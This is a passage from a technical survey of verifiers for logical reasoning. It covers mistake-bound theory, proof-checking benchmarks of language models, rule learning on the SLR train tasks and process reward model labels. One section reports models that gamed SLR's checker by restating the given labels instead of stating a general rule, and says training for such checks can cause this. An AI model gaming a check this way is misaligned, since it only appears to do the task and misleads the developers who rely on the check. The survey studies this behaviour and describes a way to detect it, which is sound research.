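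| 1 | 1,447 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 184 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 71 | 1 | 20 |
| 19 or more | 20 | 1 | 20 |

In the last column, forbidding false acceptances does not increase the number of mistakes the learner must make, because each false rejection reveals another permitted axiom. In other classes, it makes that number unbounded. In one of the paper's examples, steps are points in space, and a single hidden direction determines which steps are legitimate. In three dimensions, an opponent can force an unlimited number of mistakes if the learner may make at most one false acceptance. If two are allowed, the learner can avoid making more than two mistakes in total.

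Balcan and colleagues calculate the best possible result for any class using a mistake tree, which represents an opponent's strategy. Each node is a step for the learner to judge, with one branch for YES and one for NO. The opponent always reveals the answer that the learner did not give, so a YES branch means a false rejection and a NO branch means a false acceptance. At least one candidate must agree with all the answers along each path, because a perfect candidate is assumed to exist.

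In one example, four candidates each reject a different one of the steps A, B, C and D and accept the other three. The opponent asks about A, then B, then C. If the learner rejects all three, the opponent can reveal YES each time, because those answers fit the candidate that rejects D, and the learner makes three false rejections. If the learner accepts A instead, the opponent reveals NO, which leaves only the candidate that rejects A, so the learner makes no more mistakes. The opponent can thus force three mistakes if false acceptances are forbidden, but only one if a single false acceptance is allowed.

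If k false acceptances are allowed, the general measure is the largest m for which some tree has at least m nodes on every path with at most k NO branches. Balcan and colleagues prove that m is exactly the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. At each step, the optimal learner works out how many further mistakes could follow if each verdict were wrong, and chooses the verdict with the smaller number. These calculations may be too slow in practice, and the paper leaves efficient versions as an open problem.

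A developer can also weight each kind of mistake by its severity instead of setting a fixed allowance. In the class where each candidate rejects one derivation, accepting everything is the best strategy unless a false acceptance is weighted more than 1,048,575 times as heavily as a false rejection. A complete ban on false acceptances can therefore imply a trade-off that few developers would choose if they saw the numbers.

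### Strengthening a weak generator

A step-by-step verifier can make an unreliable generator much more reliable. Suppose a language model writes a correct next step with probability one half whenever all the previous steps are correct. Its chance of completing a 20-step derivation without an error is then about one in a million. With a perfect verifier, the model can retry each step until the verifier accepts it. With up to 12 attempts per step, it completes the derivation with probability above 99%, using at most 240 attempts in total.

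Balcan and colleagues show how to train a verifier for this purpose:

1. The generator and the current verifier work together on random problems, and the verifier accepts or rejects each proposed step.
2. An expert labels the steps, and the learner updates the verifier after a mistake.
3. The developer tests all the resulting versions on new problems and keeps one with few mistakes of each kind.

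The system outputs either a derivation or "I don't know". The verifier's false acceptances set an upper limit on how often the system outputs a wrong derivation, while false acceptances and false rejections can both increase the number of refusals. If the learning method never makes false acceptances, the system never outputs a wrong derivation. The result also holds for a group of generators if, for each next step, at least one generator is likely enough to find it. For example, one generator might handle the algebra and another the induction.

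The theorem requires every correct opening to have a correct continuation that the generator can find. Balcan and colleagues note that the expert must therefore judge progress as well as logic. This is harder than checking a rule, because the expert must judge whether a derivation can still be completed in the remaining steps, and deciding whether a short derivation exists is NP-complete.

The training also has to use the learner's own mistakes. Behaviour cloning, which here means training on records of the generator working with a perfect verifier, isn't enough. Those records contain no false rejections, so they don't show what the generator does after one.

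Balcan and colleagues construct a generator whose proposals change after a false rejection. It normally proposes steps either from a small set, in which a fixed share is wrong, or from a huge set, in which only one step is wrong. After a false rejection, it proposes the huge set's wrong step half the time. The training records almost never contain this step, so the learned verifier must either reject a large share of unfamiliar steps or risk accepting the wrong one. To reach the same false acceptance rate without many false rejections, behaviour cloning can need more training records by a factor proportional to the size of the small set.

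The generator in this proof is artificial, since its behaviour depends on which step is secretly wrong. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for behaviour cloning but doesn't show that real language models behave this way. It weakens the argument that false rejections do little harm because the generator can try again, since a false rejection can lead the generator to propose steps that the verifier misjudges.

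### From formal labels to ordinary reasoning

It takes little effort to label formal derivations with exact tools, so a developer may want to train a verifier on those derivations and then use it on ordinary prose. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) tries to explain why this might work by analysing FOVER, a method that trains process reward models on step labels from the logic solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle. The FOVER paper reports that the models also improved at judging other kinds of reasoning.

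The bound in *VeriBound* is PAC-Bayesian, which means that it applies to the average error of networks drawn from a probability distribution that training produces. It states that the error on new tasks is at most the sum of:

- the error on the training data
- the share of wrong labels
- the distance D between the training steps and the new steps
- 2D times a measure of how sharply the network's score can change when its input changes
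- terms for the complexity of the networks and for how far training moved the distribution, which usually shrink as the training data grow.

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of steps. If nearly all training steps use Isabelle's notation and nearly all new steps are in English, D is close to 1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound then gives no useful information. Adding more training steps in Isabelle's notation would not help, because it would not reduce D.

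Rahman and Alsharari report that their bound is only 1.5 to 2.3 times the observed error, but their figures contradict their formula. For D = 0.30 they list a bound of 0.252, although the formula adds D to terms that cannot be negative, so the bound must be at least 0.30. For D = 0.05 they list an error of 8.2% and an accuracy of 78.6%, which are inconsistent if both refer to the same measurement. As they define the scores, their rule for choosing the best of several solutions selects the one with the highest total probability of error. These bounds are therefore too unreliable to predict how well a verifier trained on formal labels will judge ordinary reasoning.

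### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption that some candidate is perfect fails easily. Suppose each candidate is a list of permitted rules. A list that includes universal introduction wrongly accepts line 4 of the running example, where the name a occurs in an open assumption, and a list that omits the rule rejects correct uses elsewhere, so no candidate is perfect. A richer class could include the restriction on names. But if derivations may have gaps of any size, a perfect verifier would have to decide first-order entailment, which no program can do for statements of every length.

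If no candidate is perfect, the goal has to be an error rate close to that of the best candidate. Balcan and colleagues prove a bound for this case in which the amount of data grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For 2²⁰ candidates, the bound requires about 351,000 derivations to come within one percentage point of the best candidate with 95% confidence. If the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time, the learned verifier may be wrong 11% of the time. There is also no longer a guarantee against false acceptances, because all the candidates that fit the data may accept the same faulty derivation.

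*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies how to use a given, imperfect verifier. The verifier's errors can grow during generation because each new step builds on the steps already accepted. Under the paper's model of these errors, a method that occasionally erases some of the generated text provably limits this growth. This guarantee applies to a real verifier only if its errors fit the model.

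Both papers by Balcan and colleagues also assume that a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the preceding steps. This suits formal derivations, in which every line rests on earlier ones. But mathematicians often use a lemma several pages before proving it. At the lemma's first use, the verifier's input does not yet include the proof, so it cannot tell whether the step is justified. Someone would have to move the lemma and its proof forward before the verifier could check the text.

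Labelling takes the most work of all the requirements. Suppose the derivations in the 20-axiom example have 20 steps and the generator finds each next step with probability one half. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the training procedure uses about 16,000 problems before the final tests. Each problem may need up to 240 expert judgements, for a total of up to 3.8 million. Balcan and colleagues point out that if each problem has only a few correct derivations, a program can replace the experts by comparing each proposed step with a list of those derivations, but this again requires the list to be complete.

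The learning methods for streams also require every label to be correct. Majority voting permanently discards any candidate that disagrees with a label, so a single wrong label can eliminate the perfect candidate. The limit of 20 mistakes then no longer holds. Balcan and colleagues list noisy human feedback as an open problem.

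## Tests in formal logic with known answers

In formal logic, a solver or an exact checker can easily supply correct labels, so researchers can measure a learned verifier's errors against the truth instead of a human grader's opinion. This works only for statements that the solver or checker can parse, so a low error rate does not show that the verifier can judge an English proof that omits much of the argument.

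### Early networks and entailment

Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, trained small networks on 100,000 pairs of propositional formulas to predict whether one formula entails the other. They computed the labels with a satisfiability solver. If the pairs were drawn at random, a network could use superficial clues to guess the label. For example, a conclusion with many "or"s is easier to entail. The researchers therefore chose valid entailments two at a time, so that swapping their conclusions makes both invalid. For instance, p entails "p or q", and "not p and not q" entails "not q", but p does not entail "not q", and "not p and not q" does not entail "p or q". The dataset includes all four pairs, so each formula appears once with each label and a network gains nothing by looking at only one formula.

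Guessing is right 50% of the time. On 5,000 test pairs similar to the training data, a transformer scored 56.8%, slightly below the 57.1% of a network that received the symbols of each formula without their order, so these scores give no evidence that the transformer used the structure of the formulas. The best network, PossibleWorldNet, evaluated both formulas in up to 256 imagined situations, represented by random vectors, and combined the results. It scored 98.6% on the same pairs but 73.4% on 2,230 pairs of much larger formulas. The truth tables for these larger formulas had about 850,000 rows on average, so 256 situations correspond to about 0.03% of the rows.

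A formula A entails B exactly when "A and not B" is unsatisfiable. Chen and Yang (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, argue that graph networks have more difficulty establishing unsatisfiability than satisfiability. These networks represent a formula as a graph and repeatedly pass messages between its clauses and variables. Proving a formula unsatisfiable requires ruling out every assignment. Complete solvers do this by changing the formula as they search, but the network's graph stays fixed. Chen and Yang show that the network can imitate WalkSAT, a local search that flips one variable at a time and can never establish unsatisfiability. They state that they have not proved the task impossible for graph networks, and a network might reach the right answer without copying a solver's steps.

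With large language models, researchers can explain the rules in a prompt instead of training a network on them. The model can also write out intermediate steps, so the circuit-complexity limits on a single forward pass no longer apply.

### Checking complete proofs

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) contains the most detailed test of proof checking. Its proof language, NDL, covers propositional logic and has only 24 inference rules, so a prompt can describe all of it. The line "B BY mp on premise-1, A" means that the formula B follows by modus ponens, which derives B from "if A, then B" and A. A block that begins with "assume A" treats A as given until the block closes. After that, the only result the proof can use from the block is the conditional "if A, then C", where C is the block's last line.

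The main set contains 300 proofs, half of them correct. A theorem prover generated 38, and the researchers inserted random errors into some of these. Four language models wrote the other 262, and any errors in those are the models' own. Ninety percent of the proofs have fewer than 50 steps. An exact checker supplied the labels, but the researchers had to decide which slips, such as a missing semicolon, to ignore.

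Each of 24 models had to give a verdict and, if it rejected the proof, identify the first error. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct verdict (of 300) | Correct verdict, with the first error identified if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 82% | 73% |
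| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 23% |
| Coin toss | 50% | – |

The weak models erred in opposite directions. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, while Llama accepted 84% of them. The strongest models tended to make more false acceptances, which the paper calls type-1 errors, than false rejections. But a model that gives the correct verdict 97% of the time makes only about nine errors, too few to compare the two types reliably.

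Developers often use a model to check its own output, which might make it lenient. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct verdicts on 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's. The model o3 did worse on its own proofs (81%) than on Gemini's (92%) and accepted more of its own faulty proofs than of Gemini's, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### Few faulty proofs among many correct ones

A second test drops the named rules. Each step has the form "p from p₁, …, pₙ", with at most five premises, and is correct if the premises entail p. A satisfiability solver can check this exactly, but a model has to solve a small entailment problem at every step, much like a reader of a semi-formal proof. Automated provers generated 300 correct proofs with a median length of about 72 steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou added irrelevant formulas to some steps and then corrupted 53 of the proofs, for example by negating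 the conclusion of a step.

Because 247 of the proofs are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is right 82% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct verdict (of 300) | False acceptances (of 53 faulty proofs) | False rejections (of 247 correct proofs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9% | 4% |
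| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 9% | 12% |
| Grok-4 | 87% | 36% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 82% | 38% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| Accept everything | 82% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 and Grok-4 have almost the same overall accuracy, but Grok-4 accepts four times as many faulty proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that false rejections were the most common error in this test. This is partly because the test had nearly five times as many correct proofs as faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.5 made about ten false rejections and five false acceptances, but was more likely to misjudge a faulty proof than a correct one.

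Some correct rejections were for the wrong reason. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both rejected 91% of the faulty proofs, but they located the error in only 75% and 64% of them, respectively. A verifier that often reports errors where there are none will reject some faulty proofs by chance. The inserted errors were fairly crude, so verifiers may catch fewer of the subtler mistakes in proofs that models write themselves.

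### Longer and more deeply nested proofs

In both tests, the stronger models' accuracy fell only slightly as proofs grew longer, up to about 50 steps in the first and 150 in the second. The kind of problem affected weaker models more. Mistral's Magistral succeeded on 40% of proofs about chains of dependent tasks but only 3% of proofs about fitting pigeons into too few holes, even though the task proofs were longer.

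Arkoudas and Batzoglou then gave the four strongest models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, each with about 215 "assume" blocks, typically nested five or six deep. They inserted a single error into each of nine proofs, so accepting everything would again give 82% correct verdicts. All four models scored lower than that, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 69%, GPT-5.2 at 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52% and GPT-5.4 at 48%.

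Most errors by the two weakest models must have been false rejections. GPT-5.4 gave about 26 wrong verdicts, and only nine of the proofs were faulty, so it rejected at least 17 of the 41 correct ones. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected at least 15. Nine faulty proofs are too few to estimate the rate of false acceptances.

Some decline is expected on longer proofs because small error rates accumulate. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 2% of correct proofs in the second test, where the average length was 87 steps. If each step carried the same independent risk, it would reject about 18% of correct proofs with 839 lines, the average in the long set, but it rejected at least 37%. The comparison is rough because the steps in the two sets differ, but it suggests that length was not the only cause. In deeply nested proofs, a verifier must also track which assumptions are still open at each line.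 The strong models' main weakness in the second test was also a family of long proofs with large formulas and many nested assumptions.

Models that were better at constructing proofs were not always better at checking them. GPT-5.4 outperformed GPT-5.2 at filling gaps in proofs but scored 18 percentage points lower at judging long proofs. All four models tested are older than GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so these results do not describe the most capable current models.

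### The same step judged differently

The language models sometimes gave different verdicts on the same use of a rule, which an exact checker would not do. In NDL, disjunctive syllogism derives one part of "p or q" from that formula and the complement of the other part. The prompt explains that B and "not B" are complements of each other. GPT-5.2 rejected correct uses of the rule in some proofs because it took "complement" to mean the formula with another "not" in front, but it accepted the same pattern in other proofs. GPT-5 repeatedly flagged a proof for skipping a step with a double negation, but accepted the same omission elsewhere.

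The written explanations sometimes contradicted the verdict. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct proof, then wrote in the error-description field that there was no error. DeepSeek-V3's error descriptions averaged 281 characters when it rejected a proof correctly and 424 when it did so incorrectly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest using description length as an easily computed warning sign, although the difference was not statistically reliable for the stronger models.

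Models also make errors in their own proofs that they can recognise in isolation. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A₁₅ from "A₁₆ or A₁₅", which is invalid because A₁₆ alone might be true. The researchers took one such error from each logically faulty proof by nine leading models and asked the model that wrote the proof whether the step was valid. The models rejected all of these steps (between 58 and 161 per model) and gave suitable counterexamples. The test contained no valid steps, so a model that rejected everything would have scored the same, but the counterexamples are evidence that the models understood the errors.

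GPT-5.2's proofs conflicted with its judgement of the individual steps in 58 of 300 cases, or 19%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn these results into a stability index, on which GPT-5.2 scores 0.62, and mistakenly interpret that score as a nearly 40% chance of such a conflict. The index includes a logarithm that magnifies small shares.

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, had five newer models write proofs that two programs behave identically. Each model then judged individual claims from its own proofs. A typical claim is that if certain conditions hold before two program fragments run, certain other conditions hold afterwards. The models agreed with the solver cvc5 on 98.8% of the claims. GPT-6.1-Sol disagreed on about one claim in 5,000 and Claude Opus 5.5 on about one in 3,300.

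Most of the claims were true, so agreement was bound to be high. The reported percentages imply that a model that accepted every claim would have agreed with the solver at least 94% of the time. Of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6%. The solver checks claims only within certain bounds, so its acceptances are not fully exact labels.

Judging claims separately also misses errors in how they fit together. In 161 of GPT-6-Luna's first attempts, the solver confirmed every claim that the model had left unproved. Yet 23 of these proofs contained a faulty connection, usually because the result for one program fragment did not establish what the next fragment required.

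### How deep a problem really is

Other tests ask whether a conclusion follows from the premises, without supplying a derivation. Their difficulty is usually given as depth, the number of steps in the proof that a program used to generate the problem. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, show that this number can be misleading. For example, from the premises a, "if a, then b", and so on up to "if e, then f", a solver can derive f with five applications of modus ponens. If the rules also allow the solver to merge two implications into one, there are 42 minimal proofs, and no step occurs in all of them.

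Juran and colleagues count the steps that every proof of a problem must contain. Problems with a stated depth of 5 average 4.7 such steps in the ProofWriter dataset but only 2.1 in FLD×2. A model could therefore do well on depth-5 problems without being able to carry out five dependent steps.

They then generated problems in which every step is necessary, using the decidable fragment of first-order logic with only one-place predicates. The model had to answer whether a statement followed from the premises, contradicted them, or did neither. The table covers the 407 problems in which the statement followed from the premises or contradicted them.

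| Necessary steps | Problems | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 29 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–7 | 73 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 8–12 | 139 | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| 13 or more | 166 | 13% | 95% | 100% |

Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. gpt-oss-120b falls below that because it usually answers "neither" when it fails to find a derivation. In every such error traced by hand, it claimed that a premise was missing although the text contained it. On the problems where "neither" was correct, the models scored 97% to 99%, so false acceptances were rare. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's perfect score shows that a current open-weight model can handle proofs of this depth.

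### Rules or surface features

A model that applied the rules of logic would give the same answers when a problem's wording changed but its logic did not. FLD×2 often expresses "every" with words such as "something", as in "something that is red is heavy", and models read these sentences as statements about a single object. When Juran and colleagues replaced only these words in 161 problems, accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although both gains are borderline statistically significant. Older models were far more sensitive to wording. In a set of planning problems about stacking blocks, renaming the objects and actions reduced accuracy from as much as 62.6% to below 5%, even though the solutions had the same structure.

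The apparent meaning of a formal statement can also mislead models. *MathAdv* (2026) tested whether models could predict if certain Lean theorems compile. Lean assigns arbitrary values to some meaningless expressions, such as the first element of an empty list, which makes some absurd-looking theorems provable. The models tended to predict that these theorems would not compile, sometimes even when they could explain the trick.

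Sometimes a surface feature of a problem predicts the right answer. Random 3-SAT formulas change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable, as *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) explains. Away from that point, a model can usually answer correctly just by comparing the number of clauses with the number of variables. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) calls the conclusions it first drew from accuracy and similar scores a misapprehension, and compares matched pairs of formulas instead.

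Models can learn such shortcuts in training. Juran and colleagues initially found that small models learned more from problems with many necessary steps. But in those problems, a "not" in the statement was a better clue to the right answer than in the others. Once they balanced the negations, 14 repeated training runs showed no clear difference on problems where the statement followed or was contradicted. They also cite a 2023 result by Zhang and colleagues, in which a network trained on problems from one generator failed on problems in the same logic from another generator.

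Models can do poorly on problems of unfamiliar length even when these are shorter than the training problems. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) trained models on syllogistic logic, which uses statements such as "all A are B", and left out the shortest inferences. The models did poorly on these, although models trained on every length handled them almost perfectly. Shorter inferences should be easier for a system that applied the rules one at a time.

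Learning when a conclusion does not follow was also difficult. Juran and colleagues trained small models on many mixtures of shallow and deep problems. Those trained only on deep problems answered "neither" for half of the FLD×2 problems that had a definite answer. With every mixture, when the researchers removed a premise that every proof needed, the models still tended to answer that the conclusion followed.

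## Judging hypotheses against examples

Deduction starts from given premises, but people often have to find those premises first, for instance by looking for a general rule that explains a set of observations. Passing a check guarantees less for such a rule than for a derivation, because the rule can fit every observation so far and fail on the next one, while a correct derivation in first-order logic stays correct whatever premises anyone adds later.

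### Three facts and a rule

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe a task as sets of background facts, positive examples and negative examples. A hypothesis is one or more rules. Together with the facts, it must entail every positive example and no negative one.

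A shortened version of their main example has three facts: Alice builds Lego for a living, Bob does too, and Alice enjoys Lego. The positive example is that Alice is happy, and the negative example is that Bob is happy. The hypothesis is the rule "a person is happy if they build Lego for a living and enjoy it". To test it on Alice, a program puts her name into the rule, finds both conditions among the facts, and derives that she is happy. For Bob it finds only the first condition, and no other rule can be used to derive that he is happy. The hypothesis passes because it entails the positive example but not the negative one.

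Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats everything it cannot derive as false, so it counts Bob as unhappy without having derived that he is. If Bob does enjoy Lego but nobody recorded it, the rule passes only because of that omission.

The full example also includes Claire, an estate agent who enjoys Lego but is not happy. The table shows what happens if she is added after the first test.

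| A person is happy if they … | Alice (happy) | Bob (not happy) | Result on Alice and Bob | Claire (not happy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| build Lego for a living | derived | derived | fails | not derived |
| enjoy Lego | derived | not derived | passes | derived, so the rule now fails |
| build Lego for a living and enjoy it | derived | not derived | passes | not derived, so the rule still passes |

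Two rules fit Alice and Bob equally well, but one of them is false of Claire. Passing a test therefore never proves a rule, though failing one refutes it permanently if the facts and labels are right.

With more examples, a wrong rule is less likely to fit them all by chance. The learning-theory bound on the training data for verifiers also applies to rules. If a developer fixes a list of 1,000 candidate rules in advance, about 100 random examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any candidate that fits them all is wrong on at most 10% of new examples from the same source. For a million candidates, about 170 are enough. There are far fewer short rules than long ones, so the bound is also a reason to prefer short rules. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) presents Popper, which tries small hypotheses first and returns the smallest one that fits. The paper describes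 better generalisation as the "claimed advantage" of such solutions.

### Tests that never finish

Whether a program can always complete the test depends on the language of the rules. Datalog is a logic language without function symbols, which build new objects out of old ones, as in "the mother of A". Cropper and Dumančić's full example has four people and four properties, so a Datalog program could derive only 16 statements. A checker can therefore list everything that follows and look up each example. The trade-off for this guarantee of an answer, as *Turning 30* (2020) notes, is that Datalog cannot express every computation.

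The finished list is also evidence for a negative answer. In one of the tasks in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model that answers "underivable" has to list every derivable statement and the fact or rule that gives it. A checker can then confirm that no rule derives anything new from the list.

If a hypothesis contains function symbols, the test is no longer guaranteed to finish. Suppose the hypothesis about Lego builders gets a second rule, "a person is happy if their mother is happy". Alice is still happy by the first rule. For Bob, a program that works backwards from the question checks whether his mother is happy, then whether her mother is happy, and so on. The hypothesis doesn't entail that Bob is happy, so it fits both examples, but the test never finishes. A better program could detect this loop, but no program can detect all such loops, because logic programs with function symbols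 can carry out any computation, which makes entailment from them only semi-decidable.

Developers therefore set a time limit and must decide how to treat a test that reaches it. If they count it as a failure, the hypothesis about mothers is falsely rejected. If they count the example as "not derived", that hypothesis is correctly accepted, but a hypothesis that entails a negative example is falsely accepted when the derivation is too long to find in time.

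Time limits can cause errors in Datalog too. Prolog, the standard logic programming language, normally works backwards from the question. If Bob and Claire are friends, the rule "a person is happy if a friend of theirs is happy" can make Prolog check Bob, then Claire, then Bob again, until the time limit stops it. A checker that lists derivable statements would finish at once.

One wrong verdict can also affect other hypotheses. Popper tests each hypothesis in Prolog with a time limit and uses failures to shrink the search. If a hypothesis fails to entail some positive example, every more specific hypothesis also fails, so Popper need not test those. In such a search, a timeout recorded as a failure could eliminate correct, untested hypotheses.

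### SLR and its symbolic judge

Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, use inductive logic programming to test language models. SLR stands for Scalable Logical Reasoning. Each task describes some trains by the properties of their cars, such as colour and length, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a Prolog rule that separates the two groups. A program generates each task as follows:

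1. It picks a hidden rule, such as "the train has a long car", either at random or by asking a language model for one.
2. It generates random trains, labels them with the hidden rule, and keeps them until it has enough of each kind.
3. It writes the prompt, together with a validation program that contains the facts and the labels.

The benchmark has 20 levels in four tiers: basic, easy, medium and hard. The first level has two trains and a hidden rule with one condition, and the last has 32 trains and five conditions. In the first five levels, each westbound train is a copy of an eastbound one except for the properties that the hidden rule mentions. This excludes many coincidental explanations.

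The symbolic judge is an ordinary program that runs the model's rule in Prolog and returns three scores. The syntax score records whether the rule is valid Prolog. The overall score is 1 if the rule covers every eastbound train and no westbound one, and 0 otherwise. The partial score is the share of trains that the rule classifies correctly. Since half the trains go each way, a rule that covers no trains gets a partial score of 50%.

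The judge never compares the answer with the hidden rule, so any rule that fits the supplied trains gets full marks. This is sensible for rules that are equivalent to the hidden one but worded differently, but it also gives full marks to rules that would classify other trains differently. The prompt calls for the shortest correct rule, but none of the three scores depends on length.

The judge's code, which Helff published in *VerifiableRewardsForScalableLogicalReasoning*, has a default time limit of five seconds. In the June 2025 version, a rule that exceeds the limit is marked as incorrect, with a partial score of zero and invalid syntax, so a correct but slow rule gets the same scores as meaningless text. In the SLR results, only 80% of o3's answers had valid syntax, compared with 100% of GPT-4o's. If the benchmark runs used this version of the code, some of o3's apparent syntax errors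 may have been timeouts.

Models found most of the simple rules but far fewer of the complex ones. Helff and colleagues report that o3 solved 99% of the basic tasks and 45% of the hard ones. GPT-5 solved 100% and 46%, while GPT-4o solved 93% of the basic tasks and none of the hard ones. In July 2026, Gemini-3-flash-preview had the highest score on hard tasks, 54%, on the same research group's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* (AIML-TUDA). The leaderboard did not include the strongest models of late 2026. These figures measure how well models find rules, not how well they judge them.

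### Passing the examples without finding the rule

Some answers pass the symbolic judge without containing a general rule. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that certain models restated the labels of the supplied trains instead of describing what the eastbound ones had in common. Such an answer classifies every supplied train correctly but cannot be used to classify others.

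The researchers detect this with a second check that is as exact as the first. They rename every train and car, leave the properties unchanged, and run the same answer again. A rule about properties gives the same results as before, but an answer tied to particular trains fails.

The table shows leaderboard results for 1,000 tasks. Only answers that pass both checks count as correct. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of false acceptances among answers that pass the first check.

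| Model | Correct, all tasks | Correct, hard tasks | Answers that pass only the first check | Share of answers passing the first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 50% | 4 | 0.5% |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 81% | 54% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 80% | 44% | 83 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 66% | 28% | 0 | 0% |
| o3 Mini | 62% | 10% | 140 | 18% |
| GPT-5 Nano, medium effort | 47% | 3% | 368 | 44% |
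| GPT-4o | 32% | 1% | 0 | 0% |

On the hard tasks, about 96% of the GPT-5 Nano answers that passed the first check failed the second. The first check correctly calculated whether the rule fits these trains, but that is not what the developers wanted to know.

In the 2026 study, Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to training that rewards a model for passing an automatic check. To test this, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the renaming check, and keeping everything else the same. For the copy trained with the ordinary check, the rewards under the two checks began to diverge after about 250 steps and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. They stayed together throughout for the copy trained with the renaming check. This is good evidence that the ordinary check can cause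 the behaviour, although it comes from a single pair of runs with a small model.

Such training does not always have this effect. OLMo-3 32B, an open model trained this way, gave no such answers, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, gave 13. Helff and colleagues also suggest that more computing time per answer makes the behaviour more common. That holds for GPT-5 Mini, whose count rises from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. But on the leaderboard, going from medium to high effort lowers the count from 368 to 325 for GPT-5 Nano and from 57 to 11 for GPT-OSS 120B.

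Software tests have the same problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a check running only visible tests can reward code that does not do what its users intended. It proposes probing the check for such weaknesses before training starts.

Renaming does not detect rules that fit by coincidence. "A person is happy if they enjoy Lego" passes on Alice and Bob under any names but is false of Claire. In SLR the hidden rule is available, so a developer could also generate new trains and check whether the proposed rule agrees with the hidden one. If they agree on 300 random trains, their rate of disagreement is below 1% with 95% confidence. Real data come without a hidden rule, so the developer has to test the proposed rule on examples that were held back or newly collected.

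### What a learned judge could add

An all-or-nothing test works badly when the data contain errors, because a single wrong label can make it reject the true rule. Cropper and Dumančić explain that most systems therefore look for rules that cover many positive examples and few negative ones. Aleph, a well-known system, by default scores a rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones, and other systems also consider the hypothesis's size. These scores tolerate noise, but they are fixed formulas that don't depend on what the rule is about.

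A learned judge could use knowledge of the subject to choose between rules that fit the examples equally well. For poisonous plants, it might score a rule about leaf colour above one about the day someone collected them. This preference has to come from the judge's training, because the examples fit both rules, and it helps only where new problems resemble the training problems. It may also lead the judge to reject a true rule because the rule is unfamiliar. SLR's rules are chosen at random, so there is little subject knowledge to use.

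If the labels are reliable, a developer can limit the effect of the learned judge's errors by running the exact test first and using the learned score only to rank the rules that pass. The top-ranked rule may still be wrong, but it will not contradict any supplied example.

The SLR experiments show that a stricter exact check can be enough to stop models from restating labels. They do not show whether a learned judge would choose better rules, because both checks that Helff and colleagues compared in training were exact. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests learned judges on a different task, deciding whether a mathematical answer is equivalent to a reference answer. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, reached 92% agreement. Two models trained for this task stayed below 90%, mainly because they rejected too many correct answers. A learned judge is useful here when a fixed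 program is too rigid to recognise equivalent answers, but because it has a reference answer, it does not have to predict anything about unseen cases.

A direct test would give a learned judge several rules that fit the same examples, let it choose one, and measure how often that rule correctly labels new examples. The judge would have to do better than picking the shortest rule. SLR's generator could supply the new trains and their correct labels.

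## How process reward models are trained to judge steps

A process reward model learns from solutions whose steps are individually labeled. For steps written in ordinary prose, the labels have come from human annotators, from a language model's attempts to finish the solution, and most recently from formal tools that label prose indirectly. The meaning of "correct" differs slightly among these sources, and the model learns the meaning used in its training labels.

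### Labels from people

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed annotators a school-level word problem, a reference solution and a language model's solution. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false, or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. The second condition covers true statements that lead to a dead end. The researchers removed about 20% of the data in cleaning, which left 9,856 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions.

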